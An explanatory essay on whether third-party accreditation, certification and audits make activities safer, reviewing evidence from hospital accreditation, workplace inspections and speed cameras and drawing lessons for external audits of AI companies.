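# Does third-party accreditation improve safety? The evidence and what it implies for AI audits

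## What accreditation, certification and audit are, and how they could make an activity safer

Third-party assessment is a check of an organisation, product or process by a body that is neither responsible for it nor a customer. Hospitals, food plants, factories and listed companies all undergo it, though its name varies by trade. The assessing body compares what it finds with a standard, which is a written set of requirements, and reports the result to people who cannot easily check for themselves, such as patients or a government department. Supporters expect this to make the activity safer. That depends on several steps, each of which can go wrong, and a scheme can be expensive and widely respected without preventing any harm.

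The question is pressing for artificial intelligence because six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that they include no date for finishing the audits.

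### The terms

Most industrial schemes take their vocabulary from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) sorts checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself. An outside consultant who works under the organisation's control still counts as a first party. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the result, such as a supermarket that visits its supplier's packing plant. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Government inspection is a second-party check, because regulators represent the public that uses the product. Inspectors also have more power than private auditors, because a statute usually lets them enter a site and order changes, while private auditors generally work under a contract.

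An audit examines evidence to decide whether a claim is true or whether an organisation meets a standard. Certification is a written statement that a product, process or management system meets a standard, and it may follow an audit. According to ISO/IEC, this statement is not in itself a legal guarantee.

Accreditation has two meanings that are often confused. In healthcare, it is an outside body's approval of a whole organisation. *Licensure, Accreditation, and Certification* (Rooney and van Ostenberg, 1999) describes the usual form, in which a recognised body, most often non-governmental, sends a team of peers every two or three years to judge a hospital against published standards. In industry, accreditation is the approval of the auditors themselves, so it is clearer to call it "accreditation of auditors". An accreditation body attests that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial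 and consistent, but does not deal directly with the factory being audited.

A licence is a government's permission to operate. Licensing rules set a minimum, whereas accreditors tend to aim for the highest standard a hospital could realistically reach. Rooney and van Ostenberg note that the first permit to open often depends on basics such as water, electricity and staff qualifications, and involves no judgement about the quality of care.

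An American hospital is subject to nearly all of these. It needs a licence. To receive payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65, it must also comply with federal health and safety rules called the "conditions of participation". State inspectors can check compliance on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme. Alternatively, the hospital can pay a private accreditor, such as the Joint Commission, to send its own surveyors, as auditors are called in healthcare. A hospital accredited this way has "deemed status" and, according to the Louisiana Department of Health's *Hospital (Accrediting Organizations)*, does not have to undergo the regular Medicare survey.

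Government inspectors may visit a paint factory to enforce labour and environmental law. Separately, the factory may hire a certifier to audit its environmental management system, meaning the policies, procedures and records it uses to manage its effects on the environment. The usual standard is ISO 14001. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) lists it and ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, as the two standards people most often associate with certification. A factory that passes receives a certificate for its system, but the certificate does not attest to any particular level of emissions.

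For an AI company, the nearest equivalent is an audit that does not lead to a certificate, licence or accreditation. Suppose a developer states that its newest model will not help with cyberattacks and that thieves could not copy the model. An outside auditor would test both claims using confidential information, and would compare the company's conduct with its own safety policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing by these two tasks, verifying claims and evaluating practice against standards, and adds that the auditor needs "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor would then issue a report stating how much confidence readers can place in its conclusions.

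### The layers of an assessment system

An audit usually involves other bodies besides the auditor who visits the site. One writes the standard, and another decides who is fit to audit. A government may then rely on the result instead of inspecting the site itself, or it may ignore the result.

| | US hospital | Factory with ISO 14001 | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | CMS sets the minimum; the accreditor may add to it | ISO | The company (its own policy), regulators and industry bodies |
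| Who audits | A private accreditor | A certifier | A private audit organisation |
| Who approves the auditor | CMS | A national accreditation body | A proposed "auditor of auditors" |
| What a government does with the result | Treats the hospital as meeting Medicare's conditions | May accept the certificate, for example from bidders for public contracts | Could require audits of its suppliers, under current proposals |

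Of the systems compared here, hospital accreditation has the most legal force. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a federal rule, sets out how the agency approves an accreditor. Officials compare the accreditor's standards with Medicare's, review its survey methods and surveyor training, and check that it is solvent. Approval lasts at most six years. According to a CMS fact sheet (2026), nine accreditors are approved, and they survey more than 9,000 healthcare providers a year.

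Industry has an extra layer, in which national bodies such as Spain's ENAC accredit the certifiers. These bodies belong to an international association that maintains agreements among them. Since 1 January 2026 that association has been Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which replaced separate organisations for certifiers and laboratories, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. The association admitted 156 accreditation bodies as its first members.

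For AI, the upper layers are mostly proposals. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and a government would have the final say over its standards.

The layers need not be separate organisations. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a scheme's "owner" develops and maintains its rules, and can be a public authority, a trade association or the auditing body itself. An auditor that writes its own standard can correct it quickly when surveyors notice a gap, but it can also relax the standard when clients complain. Outsiders may not notice such a change unless someone other than the auditor reviews the text.

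### Five conditions for reducing harm

Assessment can improve safety directly when an auditor finds a dangerous practice and the organisation stops it. Five conditions must all hold for that to happen.

1. The standard covers what causes the harm. Auditors check for what is in the standard, so a hazard missing from the text can survive any number of careful visits. Example of failure: a hospital passes a check of its water supply, fire exits and staff diplomas while surgical teams spread infections between patients.

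2. The auditor can see whether the organisation meets the standard. This takes access, time and expertise. Example of failure: an auditor who can test only an AI company's public product learns nothing about a more dangerous model that the company keeps for internal use.

3. The auditor reports what it saw. Example of failure: an accreditor has sold a hospital a rehearsal of the survey, and its surveyors then leave out a fault that its own consultants had overlooked.

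4. The auditee, meaning the organisation under assessment, changes its practice and not only its paperwork. Example of failure: a factory writes the missing procedure for handling solvents and files it, and the night shift carries on as before.

5. Someone acts when the auditee does not change. Example of failure: some American healthcare providers kept their accreditation after Medicare or Medicaid had expelled them over quality and safety, a problem that CMS lists among its reasons for tightening the rules. There the government had acted and the accreditor had not.

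Because all five conditions must hold, a scheme can fail often even if each condition usually holds. If each held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about one case in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Independence is a simplification, since a credible threat under the fifth condition, for instance, makes the fourth more likely to hold. But the arithmetic shows why improving one part of a scheme can achieve so little. Longer visits, for example, do not help much if the standard omits the hazard.

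It is often hard to tell which condition has failed. In fiscal year 2019, state inspectors re-checked a sample of accredited hospitals, and CMS reports that in 42 percent of those re-checks they cited at least one serious deficiency for which the accreditor had cited nothing comparable. A deficiency is serious if it substantially limits the hospital's capacity to give adequate care or adversely affects patients' health and safety. We can't tell from this figure whether the accreditor's surveyors failed to see the fault (the second condition) or saw it and left it out or judged it minor (the third). Some of the gap may also be due to changes on the wards, since the two teams visited at different times.

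Time matters for the other conditions too. In *Hospital accreditation*, a review of 33 earlier reviews, Lewis and Hinchcliff (2023) report concerns that accreditation assesses a hospital at only one point in time and that any improvement may fade after the surveyors leave. They also report a concern relevant to the first condition, that when inspections focus on attaining the standard, the recommendations may improve management and support systems but not clinical care. AI systems change faster than hospitals do. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion accurate on the day of an audit may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold.

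### Other ways approval could matter

Approval might also reduce harm without an auditor finding and correcting a fault. The most familiar way is by informing buyers. If customers can tell safe suppliers from dangerous ones, business moves to the safe ones, and harm falls even if no supplier changes anything. Brundage and colleagues make this case for AI. They argue that without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, and each customer has to investigate alone. Informing buyers in this way still depends on a relevant standard, an honest and well-informed auditor, and buyers having a choice, which a patient in an ambulance does not have. A certificate can also be a good guide for buyers just because safer organisations are more likely to seek one (a selection effect), even if being assessed makes no organisation safer (no treatment effect).

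Insurers and courts could impose consequences that a private auditor cannot. An insurer that can compare companies' audit findings can charge a riskier company more or refuse to cover it. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers now exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are so poorly characterised. In court, an audit report could help to show whether a company took reasonable care, which gives the company a reason to act on bad findings. But if judges gave much weight to a pass, a lenient audit would give a negligent company an easy defence.

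The remaining way these schemes could improve safety is through learning, which can begin before any auditor arrives. Staff who prepare for a survey must read the standard and compare it with what they do, and may find and fix problems as a result. Some of the reviews that Lewis and Hinchcliff collected credit accreditation with encouraging hospitals to develop guidelines and make more use of clinical data. Auditors who work with several companies can also carry good methods from one to another. If most of the benefit comes from preparation, the quality of the standard matters more than the surveyor's skill at finding problems, and a scheme designer would put more of the budget into the standard. The hospital literature does little to show which of these explanations is right. Lewis and Hinchcliff judge it "largely atheoretical" and unable to explain precisely how or why accreditation might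 improve quality.

### Costs and false reassurance

Assessment takes money and attention that could have gone into safety directly. Six of the reviews in Lewis and Hinchcliff describe accreditation as adding cost and workload and drawing clinicians away from patients, and several link it to staff stress. The burden is heavier for small organisations, and some low- and middle-income countries may be unable to sustain it. Few rigorous economic studies exist, so nobody can yet say whether the benefits exceed the costs. In a competitive industry, if only some companies accept audits, the responsible ones pay and their less careful rivals gain an advantage, a concern Brundage and colleagues raise about AI.

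Another kind of harm is false reassurance, in which people trust an approval more than it deserves and drop precautions they would otherwise have taken. If 20 of 100 factories are dangerous, and an auditor catches half of those without failing any safe ones, 90 factories receive certificates and 10 of them (11 percent) are dangerous. A buyer who would otherwise have picked a factory at random is better off using the certificate, because the risk falls from 20 percent to 11 percent. But a buyer who used to visit suppliers and caught 15 of the 20 dangerous ones faced a risk of about 6 percent (5 in 85), which nearly doubles if that buyer stops the visits and relies on the certificate.

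Hospital accreditation could lead patients to trust hospitals more than they should. Some of the reviews that Lewis and Hinchcliff gathered found that accreditation can raise public confidence, but most of those that looked at safety were inconclusive, and critics point out that safety failures still occur in accredited hospitals. To show that misplaced trust has harmed patients, we would also need evidence of what they would have done without the accreditation.

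Governments can make the same mistake as the second buyer on a larger scale. Under Medicare's rules, accreditation replaces the routine state inspection, so if an accreditor does poor work, patients lose a check they would otherwise have had. State agencies still investigate complaints about accredited hospitals. But CMS suspended the look-back re-checks, the source of the 42 percent figure, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its June 2026 rule still describes them as suspended.

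## How to tell whether a scheme has improved safety

To know whether a scheme made a factory safer, we would need to know how safe the same factory would have been in the same years without it. We can't observe that, so every study has to estimate it. A poor estimate mixes the treatment effect (the change in safety the scheme caused) with the selection effect (how much safer the organisations already were when they applied).

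The study designs below are ordered from weakest to strongest. Several examples come from government inspections and speed cameras, because researchers there have had good data and sometimes random selection. These examples illustrate the methods and are not evidence about private auditors.

### Comparing organisations at one point in time

The simplest study compares certified and uncertified organisations in the same year (a cross-sectional comparison). Its estimate of certification's effect will also include the effect of anything that makes a firm both safer and more likely to seek certification, such as careful managers or spare cash.

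*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 Danish workplaces certified to a health and safety management standard with 12,297 similar uncertified workplaces. Severe accidents were 15 percent less frequent at the certified workplaces three years after certification, but they were already 14 percent less frequent two years before it. A comparison using only the later figure could therefore greatly overstate the certificate's effect. Either safer workplaces chose to get certified, or workplaces became safer while preparing for certification. Older records could help distinguish these explanations, because preparation is unlikely to account for a gap that existed ten years earlier.

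Selection can also make a useful scheme look harmful. Government inspectors often go where there has been an accident or a complaint. *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2014) points out that inspected workplaces may therefore differ from the rest in ways that researchers can't fully observe or adjust for.

### Before and after

A before-and-after study compares each organisation with its own past. This removes fixed differences between organisations, but the effects of anything else that changed over the period will look like part of the scheme's effect. If accidents are falling by 3 percent a year across an industry, a scheme that does nothing will appear to have cut them by about 9 percent in three years.

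Regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an unusually bad or good one, is harder to spot. Suppose each of 1,000 factories has a 10 percent chance of an accident every year, and a regulator inspects the 100 or so that had one this year. Even if the inspections achieve nothing, only about 10 of those 100 will have an accident next year, a fall of 90 percent. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) notes that few evaluators of healthcare programmes estimate this effect.

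British speed cameras are a good test case because officials tended to put them where there had been many accidents, and accidents at such sites tend to fall afterwards even without a camera (regression to the mean). *Costing lives or saving lives* (Mountain, Hirst and Maher, 2004) studied 62 cameras and found that fatal and serious accidents within 500 metres of them fell by 34 percent. It estimated the trend from national totals, and regression to the mean from a weighted average of each site's own record and the number of accidents that a model predicted for that kind of road. It attributed 18 of the 34 percentage points to regression to the mean and 5 to the trend, which left 11 for the cameras. About 5 of those 11 came from drivers taking other routes, where they may have had accidents instead. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 11-point fall ran from a 26 percent fall to a 9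 percent rise.

The correction also takes judgement. It reduced the estimated fall in fatal and serious collisions at a sample of British urban sites with mobile cameras from 51.6 percent to 17.6 percent. Allsop (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, argues that such corrections probably go too far. Engineers and police had picked roads with a history of speed-related collisions, so these roads were probably more dangerous than the model's typical road even in a normal year. The correction also doesn't always remove most of the effect. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) allowed for both trend and regression to the mean and still attributed a 36 percent reduction in casualties to mobile cameras in and around York.

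Anyone planning a scheme can avoid much of this dispute by collecting several years of data before the scheme starts and by not choosing participants based on one bad year.

### Matched difference-in-differences

This design compares the change among certified organisations with the change among similar uncertified ones. The comparison removes the effects of fixed differences between the groups and of any trend they share. It could still mislead if the certified group was going to improve faster anyway, perhaps because a new safety-minded director both tightened procedures and applied for the certificate.

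The calculation therefore assumes "parallel trends", meaning that without the scheme both groups would have changed equally. The result can depend on whether "equally" means by the same number or by the same percentage. Suppose accidents per 100 workers fall from 5 to 4 at uncertified firms and from 10 to 8.5 at certified ones. If both groups should have fallen by the same number, we would expect 9 at the certified firms, so the scheme seems to have prevented 0.5. If both should have fallen by the same percentage, we would expect 8, so the scheme seems to have added 0.5. Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental*, point out that there is typically no logical reason to prefer one scale. They conclude that the design deserves no more automatic trust than many other ways of analysing observational data. The calculation also assumes that firms don't change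 in anticipation of the scheme, which is wrong for any firm that improves safety before its first audit.

Matching helps when it pairs firms of the same industry and size. Matching on past accidents is riskier, and *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns that it can create bias as well as reduce it. Suppose certified firms normally have 5 accidents a year and uncertified ones have 10. A researcher who looks for uncertified firms with 5 accidents will pick many that just had a lucky year. Their accidents then rise back towards 10 while the certified firms stay near 5, so certification appears to have prevented accidents even if it had no effect.

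*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected Californian workplaces with 409 matched ones. Injuries fell by 9.5 percent after inspection, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's review of the paper. Despite the title, the reviewers classed the study as nonexperimental, because the researchers did not have the list from which inspectors had drawn the random names. The researchers had to find their own comparison firms, which might have included some that inspectors had selected and then skipped. The reviewers rated the evidence "moderate" because the two groups had similar injury trends beforehand. The department reserves "high" for well-run randomised trials.

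### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who undergoes assessment, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. Statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. Trends and regression to the mean affect both groups alike.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, ran such a lottery for practical reasons. Each year it drew up lists of workplaces with high injury rates, and many local offices could not inspect all of theirs. Johnson, Levine and Toffel explain in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that an office entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random.

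Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces. Workplaces chosen by lottery for inspection had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over four years than the others, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). This understates the effect of an inspection, because only about 80 percent of the chosen workplaces received one, while 24 percent of the others received one later. Dividing 3 percent by the 56-point difference gives about 5 percent per inspection, although the later timing of the control group's inspections makes that a rough figure. Excluding the chosen workplaces that were not inspected could reintroduce selection bias, because they may differ from the rest. In the published paper, which follows workplaces for five years, Johnson and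 colleagues (2023) estimate a 9 percent reduction per inspection, so the size of the estimated effect depends on the analysis even when a lottery decides which workplaces are chosen.

That is a good reason to choose the analysis in advance. The team first tested its candidate methods on 500 made-up lotteries in which the true effect was zero, looking for the method that most reliably found no effect. It then published its plan, though it later made some corrections.

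A smaller trial can easily miss a real benefit. Another evaluation of the same OSHA programme found no statistically significant effect, but according to the U.S. Department of Labor's summary (2014), its results ruled out only reductions in injuries greater than 40 percent. A true reduction of 9 percent would be consistent with that result. The confidence interval around a "no effect" finding helps show whether the scheme failed or the trial was too small to detect a benefit.

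Trials need not be expensive. Levine, Toffel and Johnson budgeted about $153,000 for theirs, because they could use records that OSHA and others already kept. But a trial's result applies only to the kinds of scheme and participant included in the lottery. OSHA's inspectors arrived unannounced at dangerous workplaces and could issue fines, so a private auditor who visits by appointment might achieve less.

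### What the scheme is up against

Suppose unchecked hospitals each have 10 serious incidents a year, while accredited hospitals and government-inspected hospitals each have 6. Accreditation prevents 4 incidents a year compared with no checks, but none compared with government inspection. A study comparing accredited hospitals with inspected ones would therefore find "no effect", which a careless reader could take to mean that accreditation is useless.

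The alternative to private accreditation for American hospitals is a Medicare survey by state inspectors, so a study comparing the two groups measures accreditation against inspection rather than against no checks at all. A government that wants to replace its inspectors with private auditors needs that comparison. If nobody currently checks an industry, the comparison with unchecked firms matters more. A study should therefore record what checks the comparison group received, including complaint investigations, customers' visits and internal audits.

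The comparison group may also respond to the scheme. A company with one inspected plant may fix hazards at its other plants, and neighbouring plants may do the same in case they are inspected next. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) studied both possibilities for OSHA inspections. If these spillovers reduce accidents in the comparison group, a trial will underestimate the scheme's benefit.

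### Process measures and outcome measures

A process measure records whether staff took a prescribed step, and an outcome measure records the harm itself. Process measures tend to overstate the safety benefit of a scheme whose standard lists the same steps. If the standard requires a written risk assessment, more firms will have one after certification, whether or not anyone is safer. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, note that safety management system standards require only processes and procedures. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts* describes a small group of certified firms with many such processes but little specific prevention, which could be just for show.

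Results for compliance and safety can differ, as they did with speed cameras. The share of drivers over the limit fell from 64 percent to about 29 percent, but the effect on serious accidents was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

But a process measure can be a good substitute when other research has tied the process to the harm. Allsop draws on a large literature finding that deaths and serious injuries vary with at least the cube of average speed. A 10 percent drop in speed should then cut them by at least 27 percent (1 − 0.9³), so a camera that slows traffic has probably saved lives even if the local casualty count is too small to show it. Few items in a management standard have such evidence. Where it is missing, evaluators should prefer to measure safety-relevant steps that the standard does not mention, since firms have less reason to take them just to satisfy the auditor.

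Outcome measures can also mislead, because they depend on someone reporting the harm. Johnson and colleagues note that an inspection could raise recorded injuries by improving a firm's record-keeping, or lower them by giving the firm a reason to hide injuries. They therefore concentrated on injuries that kept people off work, which are harder to leave out of the records. A very low count may be a warning sign. OSHA also selects workplaces for inspection because their injury rates are well below the industry average (Claims Journal, 2025).

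### When accidents are too rare to count

Suppose that 2 percent of firms have a serious accident each year and a scheme halves this to 1 percent. The usual formula for the number of observations in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accident rates without and with the scheme. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80 percent power). Filling in the numbers:

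n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,313

Each group needs about 2,300 firm-years, a firm-year being one firm observed for one year. We would expect about 46 accidents in one group and 23 in the other. The formula treats firm-years as independent, but a careless firm tends to stay careless, so a study that follows the same firms for many years would need more firm-years.

Such a trial would take a year with 4,600 firms, but about 770 years with six, three in each group. Six firms have a 30 percent chance of going ten years without a serious accident if the scheme does nothing (0.98⁶⁰), and a 55 percent chance if it halves the risk (0.99⁶⁰). An accident-free decade or a single accident would therefore be only weak evidence of whether the scheme works.

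Measuring common outcomes only partly makes up for having just six firms. Six firms can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Suppose all three audited firms did better than all three others. If audits had no effect, assigning them at random would still produce a split that lopsided, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, which is too often to pass the usual 5 percent test.

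### What to measure instead

Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a pressure alarm that an operator caught in time. They are far more common than accidents, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. But a rise in reports may mean more danger or more honest staff. In the hospital reviews that Lewis and Hinchcliff collected, increased incident reporting appears as a benefit of accreditation, whereas a factory manager might treat the same rise as a failure. Logging near misses automatically reduces this ambiguity. However, small mishaps may have different causes from disasters, so a scheme could reduce mishaps without making disasters less likely.

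Seeded faults are known faults, such as a falsified maintenance record, planted to test directly whether an auditor finds and reports them. Sample size is much less of a problem with this method. By the same formula, it takes about 36 planted faults per auditor to distinguish one who finds 80 percent of faults from one who finds 50 percent. However, planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, auditors who expect a test may be unusually careful, and nobody should plant a fault that could hurt someone. The test also doesn't show whether the organisation fixes what the auditor reports.

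An evaluator can learn more from a few firms by measuring something that varies continuously, such as emissions or the time taken to repair a known fault, every week before and after the scheme begins. If six firms join one at a time in random order, there are 720 possible orders, compared with 20 ways to choose three of the six to join, so a coincidence is easier to rule out. The weekly readings are still not independent evidence, because one good manager can affect a hundred of them. Firms may also improve the measure they know someone is watching and neglect other parts of safety.

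Auditor accuracy can also be measured on real sites by sending a second team to repeat a sample of the checks. Researchers did this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, and Medicare re-checked accredited hospitals in a similar way. The second visit should follow quickly, because conditions may change, and the second team should not know the first result. The second team can still make mistakes. Even when the teams agree, both may have missed the same hazard, particularly if they work from a standard that omits it.

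## What studies of hospital accreditation found

Reviewers have found only one randomised trial that compares hospitals in an accreditation programme with hospitals outside it. Dozens of weaker studies suggest that accredited hospitals more often take the recommended steps in treating patients. It is much less clear that accreditation prevents deaths or infections.

### What the reviews found

The strictest review is *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016), published by Cochrane, a research network that reviews medical evidence. The reviewers accepted trials, controlled before-and-after studies with at least two sites in each group, and interrupted time series, which compare the trend in a repeated measurement before and after a change. They screened 3,941 records and found two studies that met these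 criteria.

One study was the randomised trial, which took place in South Africa. The other followed infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, in England's acute hospitals before and after a programme of government inspections began. Infections were already falling, and the inspections did not measurably speed up the fall. Two years later there were about 70 more cases a quarter than the earlier trend predicted, but this estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 250 fewer to 391 more. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence from both studies as "very low", their lowest grade.

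*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021) used much broader criteria, including any quantitative study of a hospital-wide programme published in a peer-reviewed or indexed journal between January 2000 and February 2020. A study could compare accredited hospitals with unaccredited ones, with their own earlier performance, or with hospitals at another level of accreditation. Of 17,830 publications, 76 qualified, and 21 of those covered a single hospital. The South African trial was the only randomised study. Hussein works for Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditor.

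The reviewers set aside seven studies with poor methods and sorted the rest by the direction of their results. Some studies appear in more than one row.

| What the studies measured | Better with accreditation | No clear difference | Worse with accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of care and other performance measures | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Patients' clinical outcomes | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Costs and efficiency | 5 | 2 | 1 |
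| Culture and management | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Patients' satisfaction and experience | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Effects on staff, such as stress | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A tally like this gives a before-and-after study of one hospital the same weight as a comparison of thousands of hospitals, and it doesn't show how large the benefits were. Hussein and colleagues conclude that accreditation stimulates improvement, but they call the evidence on causation inconclusive.

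A more recent review, *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety* (Vuohijoki, Ristolainen and colleagues, 2025), covers Joint Commission International, the overseas arm of the largest American accreditor. Of its 14 studies, 13 reported improvements. However, the review's rules excluded studies that contained unaccredited hospitals, although it still included a Jordanian study with such a comparison. Most of the studies therefore gave no evidence of what would have happened without accreditation. Eleven of the 14 came from countries that the review classes as developing, where government rules may be less demanding and accreditation may add more.

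The best of these studies were four interrupted time series, three of them by the same research team. At a 150-bed hospital in Abu Dhabi, that team tracked 27 measures for a year before accreditation and three years after it. About three-quarters of the measures were improving just before the accreditation survey, and nearly half got worse afterwards. Average performance then settled at about 90 percent, about 20 points higher than at the start. The hospital seems to have kept much of its improvement, but the study had no comparison hospital, so we can't tell how much of the improvement accreditation caused.

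### Why the reviews disagree

The 33 reviews that Lewis and Hinchcliff examined reached very different conclusions. Ten of the 17 that looked at effectiveness suggested a benefit, while most of the 16 that looked at safety were inconclusive. The largest review included 122 studies, and another found none that met its criteria.

We can learn little from counting the reviews on each side, because they often drew on the same research and may agree only for that reason. Fourteen of the 33 reviews that Lewis and Hinchcliff counted included the same randomised trial. One review had only four studies, two of which were themselves reviews among the 33.

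Most of the disagreement between the two reviews comes from their rules for including studies. They searched much of the same literature, but Flodgren and colleagues kept two studies and Hussein and colleagues kept 76. The teams largely agree about the South African trial, which both considered too weak to generalise from, but they disagree on whether many weak studies that point the same way add up to good evidence.

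Combining many studies makes the evidence more reliable if their errors are independent, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. But these studies probably share some errors. Selection effects make accreditation look more effective than it is in most comparisons with unaccredited hospitals, and general progress in medicine does the same in most before-and-after studies. Averaging fifty studies with the same bias gives a precise estimate that is still biased. Journals may also be less likely to publish a study of a hospital that went through accreditation and saw no change, and Hussein and colleagues did not search for unpublished work.

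The reviews also combine very different programmes. The 76 studies in Hussein and colleagues cover 23 accreditation programmes in 22 countries, some voluntary and some compulsory. Accreditation could work well in one country and do nothing in another, in which case a single verdict on whether it works would be wrong about both. Brubakk, Vist and colleagues (2015) observe in *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* that the push for accreditation continues despite sparse evidence for it.

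### The South African trial

In the trial, researchers randomly divided 20 public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal into two groups of ten. One group joined the programme of COHSASA, a South African accreditor. COHSASA staff helped each hospital understand the standards, assess itself and fix the problems it found. A separate COHSASA team then surveyed the hospital for about three days. The other ten hospitals received no help or feedback until the study ended. One large hospital left the programme halfway through, and the researchers removed a hospital of similar size from the control group, leaving nine in each group.

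According to Flodgren and colleagues, compliance with COHSASA's standards rose from 48 to 78 percent in the accreditation group and stayed at 43 percent in the control group. Compliance with the criteria that COHSASA had labelled critical in advance rose from 38 to 76 percent in the accreditation group and from 37 to 38 percent in the control group.

An independent team measured eight other indicators of quality, including patient satisfaction, the completeness of medical records and sanitation. The median difference between the groups was only 2.4 percentage points. Only one indicator, nurses' opinion of clinical quality and teamwork, showed a statistically significant benefit, and most of that benefit came from a fall in the control group's score. If the eight tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34).

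The trial is too weak to show that the hospitals learned to satisfy the accreditor and changed little else. The independent team took its first measurements about seven months after the accreditor's baseline survey, when the programme was already under way, and its last only nine months after that. It would have missed any early improvement, and any that took more than a year or two. Only one of the nine hospitals had achieved full accreditation by the end.

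The compliance figures may also be biased, because COHSASA's own surveyors, or teams it hired, did the scoring and may have known which hospitals were in the programme. Even so, the bias would have to be large to produce a 30-point gap.

We also can't tell from the trial whether accreditation saved lives. The researchers had planned to measure surgical wound infections and deaths of newborns, but dropped both because the figures were not comparable between hospitals. The setting limits the result too, because more than half of the hospitals lacked soap and paper towels, and a hospital without such basics may be unable to act on good advice.

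### Steps of care in American hospitals

The best evidence that accredited hospitals improve faster is *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), by researchers at the Joint Commission and the University of California, San Francisco. The study compared 2,917 hospitals that held Joint Commission accreditation from 2004 to 2008 with 762 that never held it in those years. It used 16 process measures, such as whether heart attack patients received aspirin on arrival and whether pneumonia patients received a vaccine.

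Overall performance rose by 16.1 percentage points at the accredited hospitals and 12.0 at the others, after adjusting for starting performance, size, ownership and location. Accredited hospitals improved significantly more on 13 of the 16 measures. By 2008, an estimated 84 percent of them took the recommended steps at least 90 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent of the others.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether accreditation caused the faster improvement or whether the accredited hospitals would have improved faster anyway, perhaps because they had more money or more ambitious managers.

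Another possible explanation for the improvement is that, from 2002, the Joint Commission required accredited hospitals to collect and submit data on selected performance measures. It did not use the scores to decide which hospitals passed, but hospitals that must count how often they give aspirin may start to give it more often. If that caused the improvement, a reporting requirement without any surveyors might have achieved much the same. Schmaltz and colleagues can't separate the effect of reporting from that of inspection, because the same hospitals were subject to both.

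Some of the improvement may also have come from better record-keeping. The scores were based on patients' medical records, so a hospital could raise its score for advising patients to stop smoking by recording advice its nurses already gave. Better record-keeping is a less likely explanation for improvement on measures such as giving a clot-dissolving drug within 30 minutes, but the difference between the groups on that measure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

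### Deaths in American hospitals, and the accreditors' reply

The largest study of patient outcomes found little difference between accredited hospitals and those that state inspectors survey for Medicare. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-surveyed ones, using records of 4.2 million Medicare admissions.

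Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2 percent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 percent at state-surveyed ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points (p = 0.03). The difference was not significant by the threshold the researchers had set in advance, a p-value below 0.0125, which they chose to limit false positives across four main comparisons. For six kinds of surgery, the death rate was 2.4 percent in both groups.

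The study's conclusion that accreditation "is not associated with lower mortality" is stronger than its figures justify. The best estimate is that about 4 percent fewer medical patients died at accredited hospitals, which would matter a great deal if accreditation caused it. The data are compatible with both no benefit and a benefit twice that size.

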